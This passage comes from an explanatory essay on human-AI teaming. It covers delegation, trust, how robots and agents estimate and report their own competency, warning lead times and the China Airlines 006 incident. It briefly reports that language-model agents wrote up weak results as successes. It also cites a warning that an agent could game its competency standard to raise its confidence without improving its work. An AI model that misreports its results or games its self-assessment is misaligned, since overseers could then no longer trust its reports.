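The bids also moved little. A tool that succeeds nine times out of ten is worth up to 45 cents per attempt and one that succeeds half the time is worth 25, but participants' bids differed by only 6 cents. They had to write their own instructions for the tool, so they may have doubted themselves as well as the AI. But Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026), in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, also found that people learn slowly from an AI's results. Their 240 participants used a simulated AI to check grammar,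 plan travel and answer questions about images. As results came in, participants changed their estimates of its accuracy about half as much as Bayes' rule implies.

Participants also carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next, although its accuracy differed between tasks. For each 10 points higher they rated its accuracy at the end of one task, their rating at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. A scout could make the same mistake by assuming that a robot that is good at finding packages is also good at judging what is in them. Such misplaced confidence can cancel out the benefit of a better model. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, found that when mistakes were costly, more capable models could do worse on the cases people chose to give them.

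Practice helps only if people notice errors. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that fluent wording and citations can hide factual mistakes, so a user may never get the feedback that Marvin's partners had. Holder, Huang and colleagues, in *Designing for Bi-Directional Transparency in Human-AI-Robot-Teaming*, warn that training sessions often use polished data that shows a system at its best. They recommend training with real data from the user's own site and letting people experience the system's failures before they rely on it.

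In *Understanding Role Switching in Human-AI Collaboration through Multimodal Behavioral Signals* (2025), participants sometimes tested their AI partner by choosing a role just to see what it would do. Others took its odd decisions as signs of a skill they lacked. A scout could test a drone on an empty road before the mission, but would need to know what was really there to tell the drone's insights from its errors.

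### What the agent must know about the person

A robot needs to know the scout's limits before it hands over work. Suppose the scout spots 95% of packages when watching one robot's camera but only 70% when watching three, and the robot spots 85% by itself. The robot should send its images to the scout in the first case and rely on its own judgment in the second. Some engineers already consider people when defining a system's limits. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) describes Rødseth and colleagues' proposed "operational envelope" for ships, which accounts for the human operators' capabilities.

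An agent can estimate a person's skill from their record on similar tasks. It shouldn't assume that tasks it finds easy are easy for them. Three out of four people who were given Kelly and colleagues' questions named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened. Three out of four also left out or added a letter when listing the capital letters in a sentence.

An agent can also model how its partner reasons. One such agent, described in *Collective Intelligence in Human-AI Teams* (2022), recognised 48% of people's wrong answers. This could help it decide when to offer a second opinion, but it would still miss more than half of them.

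Workload changes faster than skill, so an agent has to estimate it during the task. Rauffet (2021), in *Tools and methods for Human-Autonomy Teaming*, combined physiological and behavioural data to classify an operator's mental workload, and examined how a system could adapt its assistance accordingly. Physiological signals can be ambiguous, since the scout's heart may be racing from a sprint rather than mental strain. The number of open camera feeds and unanswered messages would help the robot tell the difference.

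Availability depends on how soon a person can give a useful answer. Mirsky and colleagues point to methods for transferring control that weigh the quality of a person's decision against the delay and the effort of coordinating. If a robot must choose a route within 30 seconds and the scout usually takes a minute to reply, asking won't help, however good the scout's judgment is.

People have good reasons to object to this monitoring. Bodily signals can reveal illness or fear as well as workload, and a commander could use them to decide whom to promote or discipline. Soldiers and employees may not be free to refuse. The estimates can also be wrong, especially for people whose bodies respond unusually. If a robot's estimate wrongly shows that the scout is overloaded, the robot may hold back a message the scout needs. People who know they are being monitored may also change their behaviour to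 look calm or busy, which makes the data less useful.

A less intrusive option is a button that the scout presses when busy, but a badly overloaded scout may forget to press it or be too proud to. A reasonable compromise would be to estimate workload mainly from the task, collect bodily data only where it makes a clear difference, and delete that data after the mission. The scout should also be able to see and correct the robot's estimate.

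### Boundaries that move

Knowledge of a teammate's limits can go out of date. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2023) explains that people can lose track of what a robot can do as it wears out, meets uncertain surroundings or leaves the conditions in which engineers validated it. The paper's algorithm triggers a new self-assessment when the robot's observations stop matching its predictions. People's abilities also change, improving with practice and declining with fatigue.

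A setting that the user never sees can change where a language model's ability ends. When Kelly and colleagues reduced the amount of reasoning that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon did before answering, its reliability on mathematical and rule-following questions fell from 97.5% to 55.1%, but its reliability on questions about images fell only from 69.9% to 66.8%. A team that had tested the model only on images could easily have missed the larger drop.

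Updates are another cause, and a more accurate update can make a team worse. *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) examined whether updates are compatible with what users have already learned. One way to measure this is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version still gets right.

Suppose an agent fails whenever there is fog, which is 10% of cases, and never otherwise. After an update it fails only at dusk, which is 5% of cases, and fog and dusk never coincide. Its accuracy has risen from 90% to 95%. Its compatibility is 94%, because it still gets right 85 of every 90 cases the old version got right. Under the payments in the Marvin game, a person who always overrode the old version in fog earned an average of 3.6 cents per case. If they keep doing so after the update, they override correct answers in fog and lose 16 cents each time they accept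 a wrong one at dusk, so their average falls to 2.6 cents. Once they learn the new boundary, it rises to 3.8 cents.

In three high-stakes classification tasks, Bansal and colleagues found that current machine-learning algorithms did not produce compatible updates. They proposed retraining models with an extra penalty for new errors, which lets developers balance compatibility against accuracy. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) adapts this method to each user. The results varied widely. One version improved the trade-off by 72% for one user and worsened it by 21% for another.

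A developer who never allows new errors may have to give up useful improvements. The alternative is to tell people what has changed, for example that the agent now works in fog but fails at dusk. Without such a notice, people have to discover the new boundary from the agent's mistakes, which Biswas and colleagues' results suggest will be slow. An agent that learns continuously is even harder to keep up with, because there may be no single moment to announce a change.

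### Failures that neither member can foresee

Some failures would surprise even someone who had tested a model on similar questions. In one group of four spatial questions in Kelly and colleagues' test, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same question. The models got it wrong in 78 of 108 attempts, compared with only 11 of 324 attempts at the other three. The researchers had checked that the question was unambiguous and followed the same logic as the others.

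Different models tended to fail on the same questions, so asking a second agent is less of a safeguard than it seems. If two robots agree that a package is harmless, they may be making the same mistake. A person may be a better check, since people and models find different things difficult, but only if the person can do the task.

Designers can't list every failure in advance. *A Factor-Based Framework for Decision-Making Competency Self-Assessment* (2022) describes an earlier method in which experts had to assign a confidence value to every situation an agent might meet, but they could only do this for situations they had thought of.

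Designers can still limit the damage from failures that nobody predicted. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* proposes operating a remotely controlled vehicle only where it can reach a safe state without help from its operator or a working connection. The scout could likewise send a robot only to places it can leave by itself. This protects the team as long as the robot detects that something is wrong, which it won't do if it mistakes a package for a rock and drives past.

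## How an agent estimates and reports its own limits

An agent can help its teammates learn its limits by estimating them itself. Before a search, the estimate can help the scout decide whether to send a robot at all. During the search, it can help the scout decide when to take over. Afterwards, the scout can compare it with what happened and decide how much to trust the next one.

Planning software doesn't automatically assess its own limits. A planner picks the best action it can find, even if that action will probably fail. A robot facing a flooded road may choose the shallowest crossing without reporting that every crossing is too deep. To assess itself, an agent also has to compare the results it expects with the results somebody needs, which Israelsen and colleagues call a competency standard. A person sets this standard, so the agent can't lower it.

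### Factorized Machine Self-Confidence

Their framework, Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC), divides an agent's confidence into five factors. Israelsen and colleagues want to calculate these from information that planning software already produces, so that experts don't have to assign them by hand. The factors are:

- *Alignment with user intent*: has the agent understood what the user wants? A robot told to hurry might value speed above finding every package.
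- *Model and data validity*: does the agent's model of the world match reality? Its map may be older than the rubble on the road.
- *Solver quality*: is its planning program good enough for this task? It may look too few moves ahead.
- *Outcome assessment*: if the agent follows its plan, how good are the results likely to be? Even a perfect planner can't find a safe route where there is none.
- *Historical performance*: how have this agent and others like it done on similar tasks?

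A weakness in one factor can make the score for another misleading. In one simulation, a planner that had not finished its calculations produced a plan that failed on every run, so the outcome assessment gave the lowest possible score. With a finished plan, the agent did well on the same road network. A supervisor who saw only the low score would have blamed the roads, when the agent needed more computing time.

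Israelsen and colleagues worked out full calculations for only two factors, outcome assessment and solver quality. Alignment with user intent is the hardest to calculate, because there is no simple way to check that an agent's description of a task includes everything the user cares about.

To measure solver quality, Israelsen and colleagues compare the agent's planner with a trusted one on the same task. In their main example, a truck must deliver doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to intercept it. On a network of 13 junctions, planners that searched 6 to 10 moves ahead did about as well as the trusted planner. On a network of 45 junctions, planners that searched 7 or 10 moves ahead did far worse than a trusted one that searched 25 ahead. A planner that searched only one move ahead came fairly close to the trusted one and beat those that searched 4 to 19 moves ahead, so a supervisor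 could not have chosen the best planner by assuming that searching further is always better. They suspect that the planners in the 4-to-19 range detected enough danger to make the truck hesitate, which lost points, but did not search far enough to find a way round it.

### Before the task: from simulated runs to a phrase

Outcome assessment is the most developed of the five factors. It has five steps:

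1. The user sets the minimum acceptable result.
2. The agent simulates the task many times, using its plan and its model of the world. The results vary because the model includes chance events.
3. The agent works out how far each result is above or below the minimum.
4. It combines these gains and shortfalls into a score between −1 and 1.
5. It turns the score into a phrase, such as "good confidence".

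Let *G* be the average gain over all the runs, counting a run below the minimum as zero, and let *L* be the average shortfall, counting a run above the minimum as zero. In its simplest form, the score is

*score = (G − L) ÷ (G + L)*

Suppose a robot earns points for searching a road quickly and loses them for damage. In 100 simulated runs, it ends with +70 points in 70 runs and −110 in the other 30. If the scout's minimum is 0, *G* is 0.7 × 70 = 49 and *L* is 0.3 × 110 = 33, so the score is (49 − 33) ÷ (49 + 33), or about 0.20.

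Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022) used five labels to turn scores into words in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*. Scores from −0.25 to 0.25 are "fair". Higher scores are "good", or "very good" above about 0.75, and lower scores are "bad", or "very bad" below about −0.75. The robot in the example succeeds in 70% of its runs, but it would report only "fair" confidence because its failures are larger than its successes. Israelsen and colleagues also describe a version that ignores the size of gains and shortfalls and only counts the runs on each side of the minimum. It would give 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, which is "good". That version suits tasks that either succeed or fail, but the scout needs to know which version the robot is using.

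The score also depends on the minimum. If the scout raises it to 50, *G* falls to 14, *L* rises to 48 and the score becomes −0.55, or "bad", even though the robot is just as able as before.

An agent that reports only its average result, which is 16 points in this example, leaves out the risk of scoring below zero. A robot that scored exactly 16 on every run would have the same average but would never fall below zero, so its outcome assessment would be 1.

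The score also leaves out how large and how likely the possible gains and losses are. A robot with an even chance of gaining or losing 1 point scores 0, and so does one with an even chance of gaining or losing 1,000. Israelsen and colleagues point out that a moderately positive score can mean frequent small gains with a rare large loss, or frequent small losses with a rare large gain. A scout whose life depends on the robot would want to know which. One remedy they suggest is to calculate the score for a range of minimums, which would show how quickly confidence falls as the minimum rises.

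The formula printed in the 2022 paper is different, and it can't be the one the experiment used. It divides the average contribution of the results above the minimum by that of the results below it, without first measuring their distance from the minimum, and then calculates

*score = 2 ÷ (1 + e^ratio) − 1*

In the example, the ratio is 49 ÷ (−33), or about −1.48, which gives a score of 0.63 instead of 0.20. The study also set the minimum at 0. The top of the fraction is then never negative and the bottom never positive, so the ratio can't be above 0 and the score can't be below 0. If every run scored −110, the printed formula would give 0 and the robot would report "fair" confidence. Yet "bad" and "very bad" require negative scores, and participants received both labels in reports based on simulations, so the printed formula is probably a mistake. The framework's formula is the better choice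 for anyone building such a system, because it gives −1 when every run falls short.

### How people used the reports

The 2022 experiment tested whether such reports help people. Conlon and colleagues recruited 155 people online to guide a simulated robot across a grid. Participants could see obstacles only near the robot or where it had already been. Debris could knock the robot off course when it was driving itself, and hitting a crater ended the task. Participants could switch between steering the robot and letting it drive, or abort the task. They started each task with 5 bonus points and lost all 5 for failing, 3 for aborting and 0.1 for each move they made by hand.

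Before each task in the informed condition, the robot simulated the journey 100 times and displayed a sentence such as "The green robot has good confidence in navigating to the goal". In the random condition, it displayed one of the five phrases at random. All participants also did some tasks without any report. Separately, some had a robot that drove well, and others had one that chose about half its moves at random.

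Teams failed significantly less often with informed reports than with none, a moderate effect (Cramér's V of 0.22, on a scale from 0 to 1). They also aborted more tasks. This can be a sensible response to a warning, since aborting had a higher expected reward under these rules than letting the robot continue when the chance of failure was above 60%. But an aborted task can't fail, so fewer failures don't necessarily mean that the robot arrived more often.

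The reports did not significantly increase participants' stated trust in the robot's capability or reliability, but good driving increased it by about one standard deviation. This is reasonable, because the reports are meant to help people use the robot appropriately, and a report of "very bad" confidence should make them rely on it less. Participants steered more themselves after "bad" and "very bad" reports, and left more to the robot after better ones.

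People tended to act on a robot's reports about its own abilities whether or not the reports were accurate. A robot that assesses itself badly can therefore do harm. People leave it to drive into craters if it is too confident, and they do work it could have done if it is too cautious.

Israelsen and colleagues also describe an earlier study in which 255 people decided whether to authorise or cancel the doughnut truck's deliveries. Those who received both outcome and solver-quality reports performed significantly better than the other groups and stated slightly more trust. The two studies are fair evidence that advance reports improve decisions in short simulated tasks when the reports are accurate.

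### Asking about particular outcomes

A single score for the whole task may not answer the scout's question. A drone might be very likely to find a detonator but unlikely to have enough battery left to stand guard. *Competency self-assessment for a learning-based autonomous aircraft system* (Conlon, Acharya and colleagues, 2025) therefore applies outcome assessment to any result that a user can rank from worse to better, such as battery level, arrival time or the number of places visited.

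When results come in whole steps, the calculation adds 1 to each gain so that exactly meeting the minimum counts as a success. Suppose the scout wants a drone to search at least three buildings. In 100 simulated flights, it searches four buildings 10 times, three 40 times, two 30 times and one 20 times. *G* is 0.1 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.6, and *L* is 0.3 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.7, so the score is −0.08, which is "fair". Without the extra 1, the 40 flights that searched exactly three buildings would add nothing to *G*, and the score would be −0.75.

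The researchers tested this on a simulated fixed-wing aircraft that had to visit up to six targets in 60 seconds. A neural network trained on 40,000 simulated flights predicted how the aircraft would respond to its controls. For each of two wind conditions, they simulated the mission 25 times:

| Average result, with standard deviation | Calm | Wind of about 7 metres a second |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
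| Time to first target | 17 seconds (4) | 16 seconds (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |

An operator could then ask how confident the aircraft is of meeting a specific goal. For finishing with at least 40% of its battery, it would report "very good" confidence in calm air and "very bad" in wind. It would report "very good" confidence of reaching a target within 20 seconds in both conditions. For visiting at least three targets, its confidence would be "very good" in calm air, but it would give an even chance in wind. This last answer is useful because the average number of targets visited is similar in both conditions, at 3 in calm air and 2.5 in wind. The aircraft almost always visited three in calm air, but in wind it sometimes visited four and sometimes none.

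This study had no human participants, and Conlon and colleagues didn't fly a real aircraft to check the answers. Twenty-five simulated flights can also miss rare disasters. If the aircraft crashes on one flight in 20, there is a 28% chance that none of the 25 will crash. A score of 0.6 was "good" in the 2022 study but is "very good" here, so a team that uses agents from different makers would have to agree on what each phrase means.

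### During the task: reacting to surprises

A forecast made before the task can quickly go out of date. If a wall falls across the road after the robot sets out, its earlier report of "very good" confidence is worse than no report. The agent could keep the forecast current by repeating the assessment continually, but simulation takes time. Simulating 25 flights of the aircraft took 47 seconds, for a mission that lasted only 60, while analysing the results took half a millisecond.

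*Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* introduced a method that needs less computation, and *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (2024), from the same team, tested it on a real robot. The robot saves the predictions from its first set of simulations. As it drives, it compares each new observation with the prediction for that moment and runs new simulations only if the observation is surprising enough.

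The measure of surprise is the total probability of all observations that were less likely under the model than the actual one. It runs from 1 for an observation that fits the model perfectly to nearly 0 for one that is extremely unlikely under the model. For example, a ground robot's model might predict that it will be 100 metres along the road after a minute, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 5 metres. The measure is 0.55 if the robot is at 97 metres and 0.016 if it is at 88 metres. With a threshold of 0.05, only the second observation triggers a new assessment. When the robot tracks several quantities, such as its position along different axes, it uses the lowest of their measures.

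Even with a perfect model, a threshold of 0.05 will cause a false alarm in about one in 20 checks of each quantity. A robot that checks its position every second could spend much of the mission reassessing itself for no reason. In their simulations, the researchers limited this by setting a minimum spread for the predictions so that small deviations didn't count as surprising, though too wide a spread would hide real problems.

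In the 2024 experiments, the robot followed a fixed route over about 4 metres of laboratory floor. Sometimes the route had sandbags or a cardboard box that the robot's model didn't include. In those runs, its observations matched its predictions significantly less well than when the model was accurate, both in simulation and on the real robot.

The researchers also tried seven thresholds in simulation. At higher thresholds, the robot reassessed itself more often and its confidence stayed closer to what continual reassessment would have produced (the correlation between threshold and error was −0.75), but it spent more of its time computing (a correlation of 0.86). Checking one observation took 0.003 seconds, while a full assessment took 46 seconds. Designers can choose a threshold to suit the mission. The researchers suggest that a Mars rover should reassess itself readily, while a city food-delivery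 robot should avoid needless delays.

In ten live demonstrations, someone put a cardboard box in the robot's path. The robot stopped, reassessed itself and reported "very bad confidence". The supervisor steered it around the box and handed back control. The robot reassessed itself again, reported "very good confidence" and drove on to the goal. The demonstrations show that the system works from end to end, but the supervisor was the study's first author, who knew exactly what the reports meant.

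In the earlier simulation, Conlon and colleagues had a robot choose which of three places to deliver supplies to, with 100 attempts under each condition. When obstacles stayed where the robot expected, a single assessment at the start worked as well as reassessing along the way. When they moved, reassessment led to significantly more deliveries. It also raised the robot's confidence when obstacles disappeared. A scout needs to report increases in confidence as well as decreases, since a robot that reports only decreases may stay idle long after the road is clear.

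A ground robot can stop to reassess itself, but a fixed-wing aircraft has to keep moving to stay in the air. If its assessment takes 47 seconds, the situation may have changed again before the operator receives the answer. Reusing parts of old simulations would save time, but the event that prompted the new assessment may have made the old ones useless.

### Checking the designers' assumptions

*Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) starts from the assumptions behind a robot's design instead of simulating the whole task. A ground robot's software might assume that the wheels grip the road, the camera is clean, the map is correct and packages don't move. The robot should perform about as well as it did in testing if these assumptions hold, and will probably do worse if some fail.

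The method has three phases. Designers first list the assumptions and write a small program to check each one, for instance by comparing how far the wheels have turned with how far the robot has moved. They also write programs that measure progress on the task. The robot then records the results of these programs over time. Finally, it uses records of earlier runs to estimate how much the present pattern of broken assumptions will change its usual performance, and compares this estimate with the standard it has to meet.

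Cao and colleagues tested this method on a simulated robot in a maze, another in open space, and a real robot that arranged coloured blocks on a table. They report that the method predicted performance accurately, even when they changed the robot or its surroundings partway through a trial. It can be used both before and during a task.

One advantage is that a failed check can suggest a remedy. From a surprise score, the scout learns that the robot isn't where it expected to be, but not why. If the report is that the wheels are slipping, the scout can try sending the robot along the pavement. The past records also help to separate harmless failures from serious ones. For example, a dirty rear camera may make no difference on a straight road.

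Israelsen and colleagues doubt that designers can list every assumption that matters. A complicated robot may depend on a huge number of them, and checking them all could take more computing than the task. A broken assumption may also only change the odds of success. In their example, a doughnut truck might escape a motorcycle gang because the gang's motorcycles break down. Instead of listing assumptions, they look at the combined effect of all of them on the results, but this covers only the effects that the simulation reproduces.

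Cao and colleagues object in turn that FaMSeC has no systematic way to find every relevant factor and combine them into an overall confidence. They also admit that their own checks take work that could have gone into building a better robot. The two methods fit together fairly well, since the assumption checks could trigger a new simulation, which could estimate how a slipping wheel would affect the convoy's arrival.

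### After the task: scoring the forecasts

A robot that reports 90% confidence and then fails hasn't necessarily made a mistake, since it should fail one time in ten. To find out whether its confidence is justified, someone has to compare many forecasts with their results. Israelsen and colleagues recommend the Brier score for this. If *p* is the forecast probability of success, and *o* is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, the score is the average of

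*(p − o)²*

over all the tasks, and lower is better. Suppose a robot forecasts a 90% chance of success on each of ten searches and succeeds in six. Its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. If it had forecast 60% each time, its score would have been 0.24.

The second set of forecasts is well calibrated, because tasks forecast at 60% succeed about 60% of the time, but it doesn't help the scout choose which searches to give the robot. If the robot had forecast 90% for the six searches that succeeded and 10% for the four that failed, its Brier score would have been 0.01, and the scout could have sent someone else on those four. A useful self-assessment has to match the agent's average success rate and also separate the tasks it can do from those it can't.

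The Brier score measures only how accurate the forecasts are, so a robot that fails every search gets a perfect 0 if it always predicts failure with certainty. The team would still want a better robot, but they would know from its forecasts not to rely on this one.

The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) asked for broader tests in its Competency-Aware Machine Learning programme. According to Israelsen and colleagues, research teams had to specify measures of four things:

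- *coverage*: whether the assessment includes everything that affects the agent's competency;
- *correctness*: whether the agent knows what effect each of these influences has;
- *fidelity*: whether it predicts its level of competency accurately;
- *reliability*: whether it then maintains that level.

The Brier score mainly tests fidelity. A robot whose assessment ignores rain could still score well in a dry month, and this failure of coverage could go unnoticed. The programme concerned agents that did not use these assessments to improve their own performance. Israelsen and colleagues warn that an agent that did use them this way could learn to exploit loopholes in the standard, raising its confidence without improving its work.

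### Language-model agents

Language-model agents are harder to assess this way because they usually have no separate model with which to simulate a task. Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that full predictions of outcomes are much harder to get from agents that learned to act without learning such a model. A language model can give its chance of success when asked, but it generates that number as text, without simulating the task.

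In the 2026 tests by Kelly and colleagues and by Epoch AI, models often gave no warning of their mistakes and wrote up weak results as successes, so there is little reason to rely on these agents' own accounts of their work. But those tests covered what models reported alongside or after their work. A scout deciding whether to delegate a job needs a forecast beforehand, and an agent could be better or worse at forecasting.

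Long tasks make forecasting harder because small risks add up. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right and can't recover from an error, it has only a 61% chance of completing 50 steps. An agent that judges its chance of finishing by how manageable each step looks will be far too confident. Simulating the whole task accounts for this, because one failed step makes the simulated run fail.

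A team can get some of the same benefit by having the agent attempt similar tasks many times in a test environment and counting the successes. The team could also ask the agent for a probability of success before it starts, halfway through and at the end, and calculate a Brier score for each stage. If the forecasts don't improve as the work goes on, the agent isn't learning much from its progress. But someone other than the agent has to decide which attempts succeeded. Past results on similar tasks are also a weaker guide for language models than for most machines, because language models' failures are more scattered.

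### When the agent's model is wrong

A serious weakness of all the methods based on simulation is that the agent's model of the world may be wrong exactly where the agent fails. Suppose part of the road is deep mud, but the ground robot's model treats all roads as firm. Its wheels grip in every simulated run, so it reports "very good" confidence and then gets stuck. Running 10,000 simulations instead of 100 would make the estimate more precise but no more accurate.

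According to the paper on the 2022 experiment, the "informed" reports came from simulations of the robot's normal driving program. But some participants had a robot that chose about half its moves at random. If the simulations left out the random moves, even the informed reports overstated how well these participants' robot drove.

Israelsen and colleagues compare the problem to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who are bad at something overestimate their ability because they lack the knowledge to see their mistakes. They partly address it by having the agent assess its own assessment. The outcome score is believable only if the solver is good enough, and both depend on a valid model. If the model-quality score is low, people should distrust a high outcome score.

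The surprise measure can provide this second check during a task. The robot in the mud would detect that it was moving more slowly than predicted and start a new assessment. But if it can't identify mud as the cause, it will simulate the rest of the journey on firm ground again and may report "very good" confidence a second time. The 2024 robot avoided this because the researchers had attached printed tags to the obstacles, which helped it identify them and add them to its model. On a real road, a robot might detect an object without being able to distinguish a cardboard box from a concrete block of the same size.

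When a robot can't explain a surprise, it should report that its predictions are failing, and the scout should disregard its outcome score until someone finds the cause. The display in the 2024 demonstrations showed the supervisor both the outcome score and the model-quality score, which would have allowed this. The researchers also suggest that a supervisor could fill gaps in the robot's model. For example, a scout who can see the mud could mark it on the map so that the next simulation would include it.

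Some errors produce no mismatch between what an agent predicts and what it observes. A robot that mistakes a package for a rock keeps to its planned route and speed, so its position still matches every prediction. As Israelsen and colleagues write, an agent can "only detect whatever it is designed to look for". To find this kind of error, someone has to place packages at known positions, send the robot past them in different weather and light, and count how many it misses.

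## Why present status is not enough: the argument for showing future difficulties

An agent that can estimate its own limits still has to tell its teammates in time. It could report only its present state and leave them to draw their own conclusions. The argument for disclosing more than that has four premises:

1. People need time to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and do it.
2. The options that would help disappear as the problem gets closer.
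3. Someone who has delegated a task is badly placed to foresee where the agent will struggle.
4. The agent often has the information that would let them foresee it.

If all four are true, an agent should disclose the difficulties it expects while its teammates can still do something about them.

### The lead-time condition

Lead time is the time between learning of a coming difficulty and the last moment at which action still helps. A warning comes early enough if

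*t(last) − t(warning) ≥ T(notice) + T(understand) + T(decide) + T(act)*

The left side is the lead time and the right side is the person's response time. Each remedy has a different deadline, so a warning can come early enough for some remedies but too late for others.

In the earlier example, the convoy arrives at minute 25, but the ground robot will finish its search 5 minutes later because rubble slows it down once it leaves the open tarmac at minute 10. Suppose the scout needs 4 minutes, one for each of the four steps, and has three possible remedies. A second robot could search the last 100 metres from the far end, but it must leave by minute 12 because it needs 8 minutes to drive there and 5 to search. The convoy could take another route if it turns off at a junction it passes at minute 14. Or the convoy could stop just short of the road and wait in the open, where it would be an easy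 target.

| Remedy | Last moment it helps | Latest useful warning |
|---|---|---|
| Send the second robot | minute 12 | minute 8 |
| Divert the convoy | minute 14 | minute 10 |
| Stop the convoy | minute 24 | minute 20 |

At minute 9, the first robot is still on open tarmac. It is moving at full speed, its camera and radio work, its battery is nearly full, and it has found nothing suspicious, so every light on the scout's screen is green. Yet the road can no longer be clear by minute 25, because a warning about the second robot would have been useful only until minute 8. If the scout first notices the robot slowing down at minute 11, by then it is also too late to divert the convoy.

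If the robot had had pictures of the rubble before it set out, it could have warned the scout at minute 0. That would have given the scout 12 minutes to send the second robot, three times as long as needed.

### How long people take to respond

The best measurements of response time come from research on cars that drive themselves until they reach a limit and then ask the driver to take over. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Takeover time ran from the request, or from the event that made a takeover necessary, to the driver's first braking, steering or button press. The 520 average takeover times reported in the studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

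Drivers holding a phone or another device took 1.33 seconds longer on average to take over. Drivers taking over for the second time in an experiment were a second faster than the first time. The next two comparisons rest on five or fewer studies each. Drivers responded 1.41 seconds sooner to a sound or a vibration than to a purely visual request, and 0.54 seconds sooner if they could anticipate the request, for example from the weather or because requests came on a schedule. This last result is direct but thin evidence that knowing about a difficulty in advance speeds up the response to it.

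A driver who is slow to take over from an automated car doesn't always need the time. Drivers took 1.35 seconds longer to take over when the car allowed more time. In one study that gave them a 60-second countdown, they took almost 20 seconds on average.

Averages also hide the drivers a warning is most likely to fail. In a 2020 presentation, *Transition from automated to manual driving*, two members of the same team, Martens and Zhang, point out that individual drivers could have taken much longer than the averages, and that collisions are outliers. They add that the analysis measured how quickly drivers took over, not how well. A driver who takes over in two seconds but swerves into the next lane would still have a good takeover time.

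Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles on how much warning drivers should get. They propose that a car predict how long its driver will take to respond and add a buffer. This is close to the lead-time condition. The buffer covers errors in the prediction and the time needed to complete the manoeuvre calmly. Across the studies they compared, drivers took an average of 2.65 seconds to start steering or braking, and the recommended warnings implied an average buffer of 6 seconds. The total of 8.65 seconds is more than three times the average response time, and a car at 120 kilometres an hour travels nearly 290 metres in that time.

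The recommendations ranged from 5 to 15 seconds, partly because the studies used different traffic, speeds and measures of success. None of these figures applies directly to the scout, who may have to read a map and consult a commander. They still show that a system should not base its warnings on the average time to a first reaction, since many people take longer to react and must then complete the rest of the response.

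### Why people who delegate see less coming

People who supervise automation often lose track of what it is doing, which researchers call being "out of the loop". The National Academies committee gives three causes. People are poor at monitoring, especially when they trust the system. The system may give them little feedback. And people pay less attention to work they are not doing themselves.

Better automation can make this worse. The committee cites the "lumberjack effect", in which more automation improves results while it works but worsens them when it fails, because people have come to depend on it. Endsley's "automation conundrum" is that the more reliable automation is, the less likely its supervisors are to have the information they need to take over. They may also be out of practice, which Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983 because the cases left for people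 tend to be the hardest.

Not all of this is carelessness, because the robot is sent down the road so that the scout can do something else, such as watch for gunmen. A scout who constantly watched the robot's camera could foresee more of its difficulties, but would gain much less from having a robot.

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots and their cockpit computers in the 1990s, described *automation surprises*, in which a pilot expects the automation to do one thing and it does another or does nothing. Often the automation is working as its designers intended, but the pilot has lost track of which mode it is in or what will make it change modes. By the time the aircraft's behaviour shows that the pilot's forecast was wrong, the pilot has lost some of the time available to respond.

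More information on a screen will not solve the problem by itself. The National Academies committee points out that transparency helps only once a person is paying attention to the system, and that people are most likely to miss events that are rare, unexpected and inconspicuous. If the scout has to look for a forecast of trouble, it could therefore go unnoticed.

### China Airlines Flight 006

On 19 February 1985, China Airlines Flight 006 was carrying 274 people from Taipei to Los Angeles. The Boeing 747 was cruising on autopilot at 41,000 feet, about 300 nautical miles from San Francisco. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *China Airlines Boeing 747-SP Accident Report* (1986), turbulence was making the aircraft's speed fluctuate, and an automatic system kept adjusting the thrust. At 10:11:10 this system began to increase the power of all four engines. Three responded,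 but the outer engine on the right did not, and about a minute and a half later it flamed out.

With more thrust on the left than on the right, the aircraft tended to yaw and roll to the right. Pilots learn to correct this with the rudder. The autopilot could not control the rudder, so it held the wings steady by turning the control wheel further and further to the left. It could turn the wheel at most 22.9°.

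| Time | Control wheel | Wings |
|---|---|---|
| 10:12:30 | 7° left | 2° left |
| 10:13:10 | 20° left | 3° left |
| 10:13:43 | 22.9° left (the limit) | 3° left |
| 10:13:58 | 22.9° left | level |
| 10:14:33 | 22° left | 23° right |
| 10:14:50 | 20° left | 64° right |

The captain was occupied first with the engine and then with the falling airspeed. He told the flight engineer to restart the engine, although 30,000 feet was the highest altitude at which a restart was likely to work. The first officer asked air traffic control for permission to descend. At about 10:14:30, the captain took the autopilot out of altitude hold and used it to lower the nose. The speed kept falling, so at 10:14:50 he switched the autopilot off to lower the nose faster by hand. By then the aircraft had rolled far to the right.

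The aircraft rolled onto its back and fell more than 10,000 feet in 33 seconds. The pilots were in cloud, and when they saw the horizon spinning on their instruments, both concluded that the instruments had failed. They regained control only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and the captain could see the real horizon. He levelled off at about 9,500 feet. The descent had torn large pieces off the tail and subjected everyone on board to forces of up to five times gravity. The aircraft landed safely at San Francisco, but two people were seriously injured.

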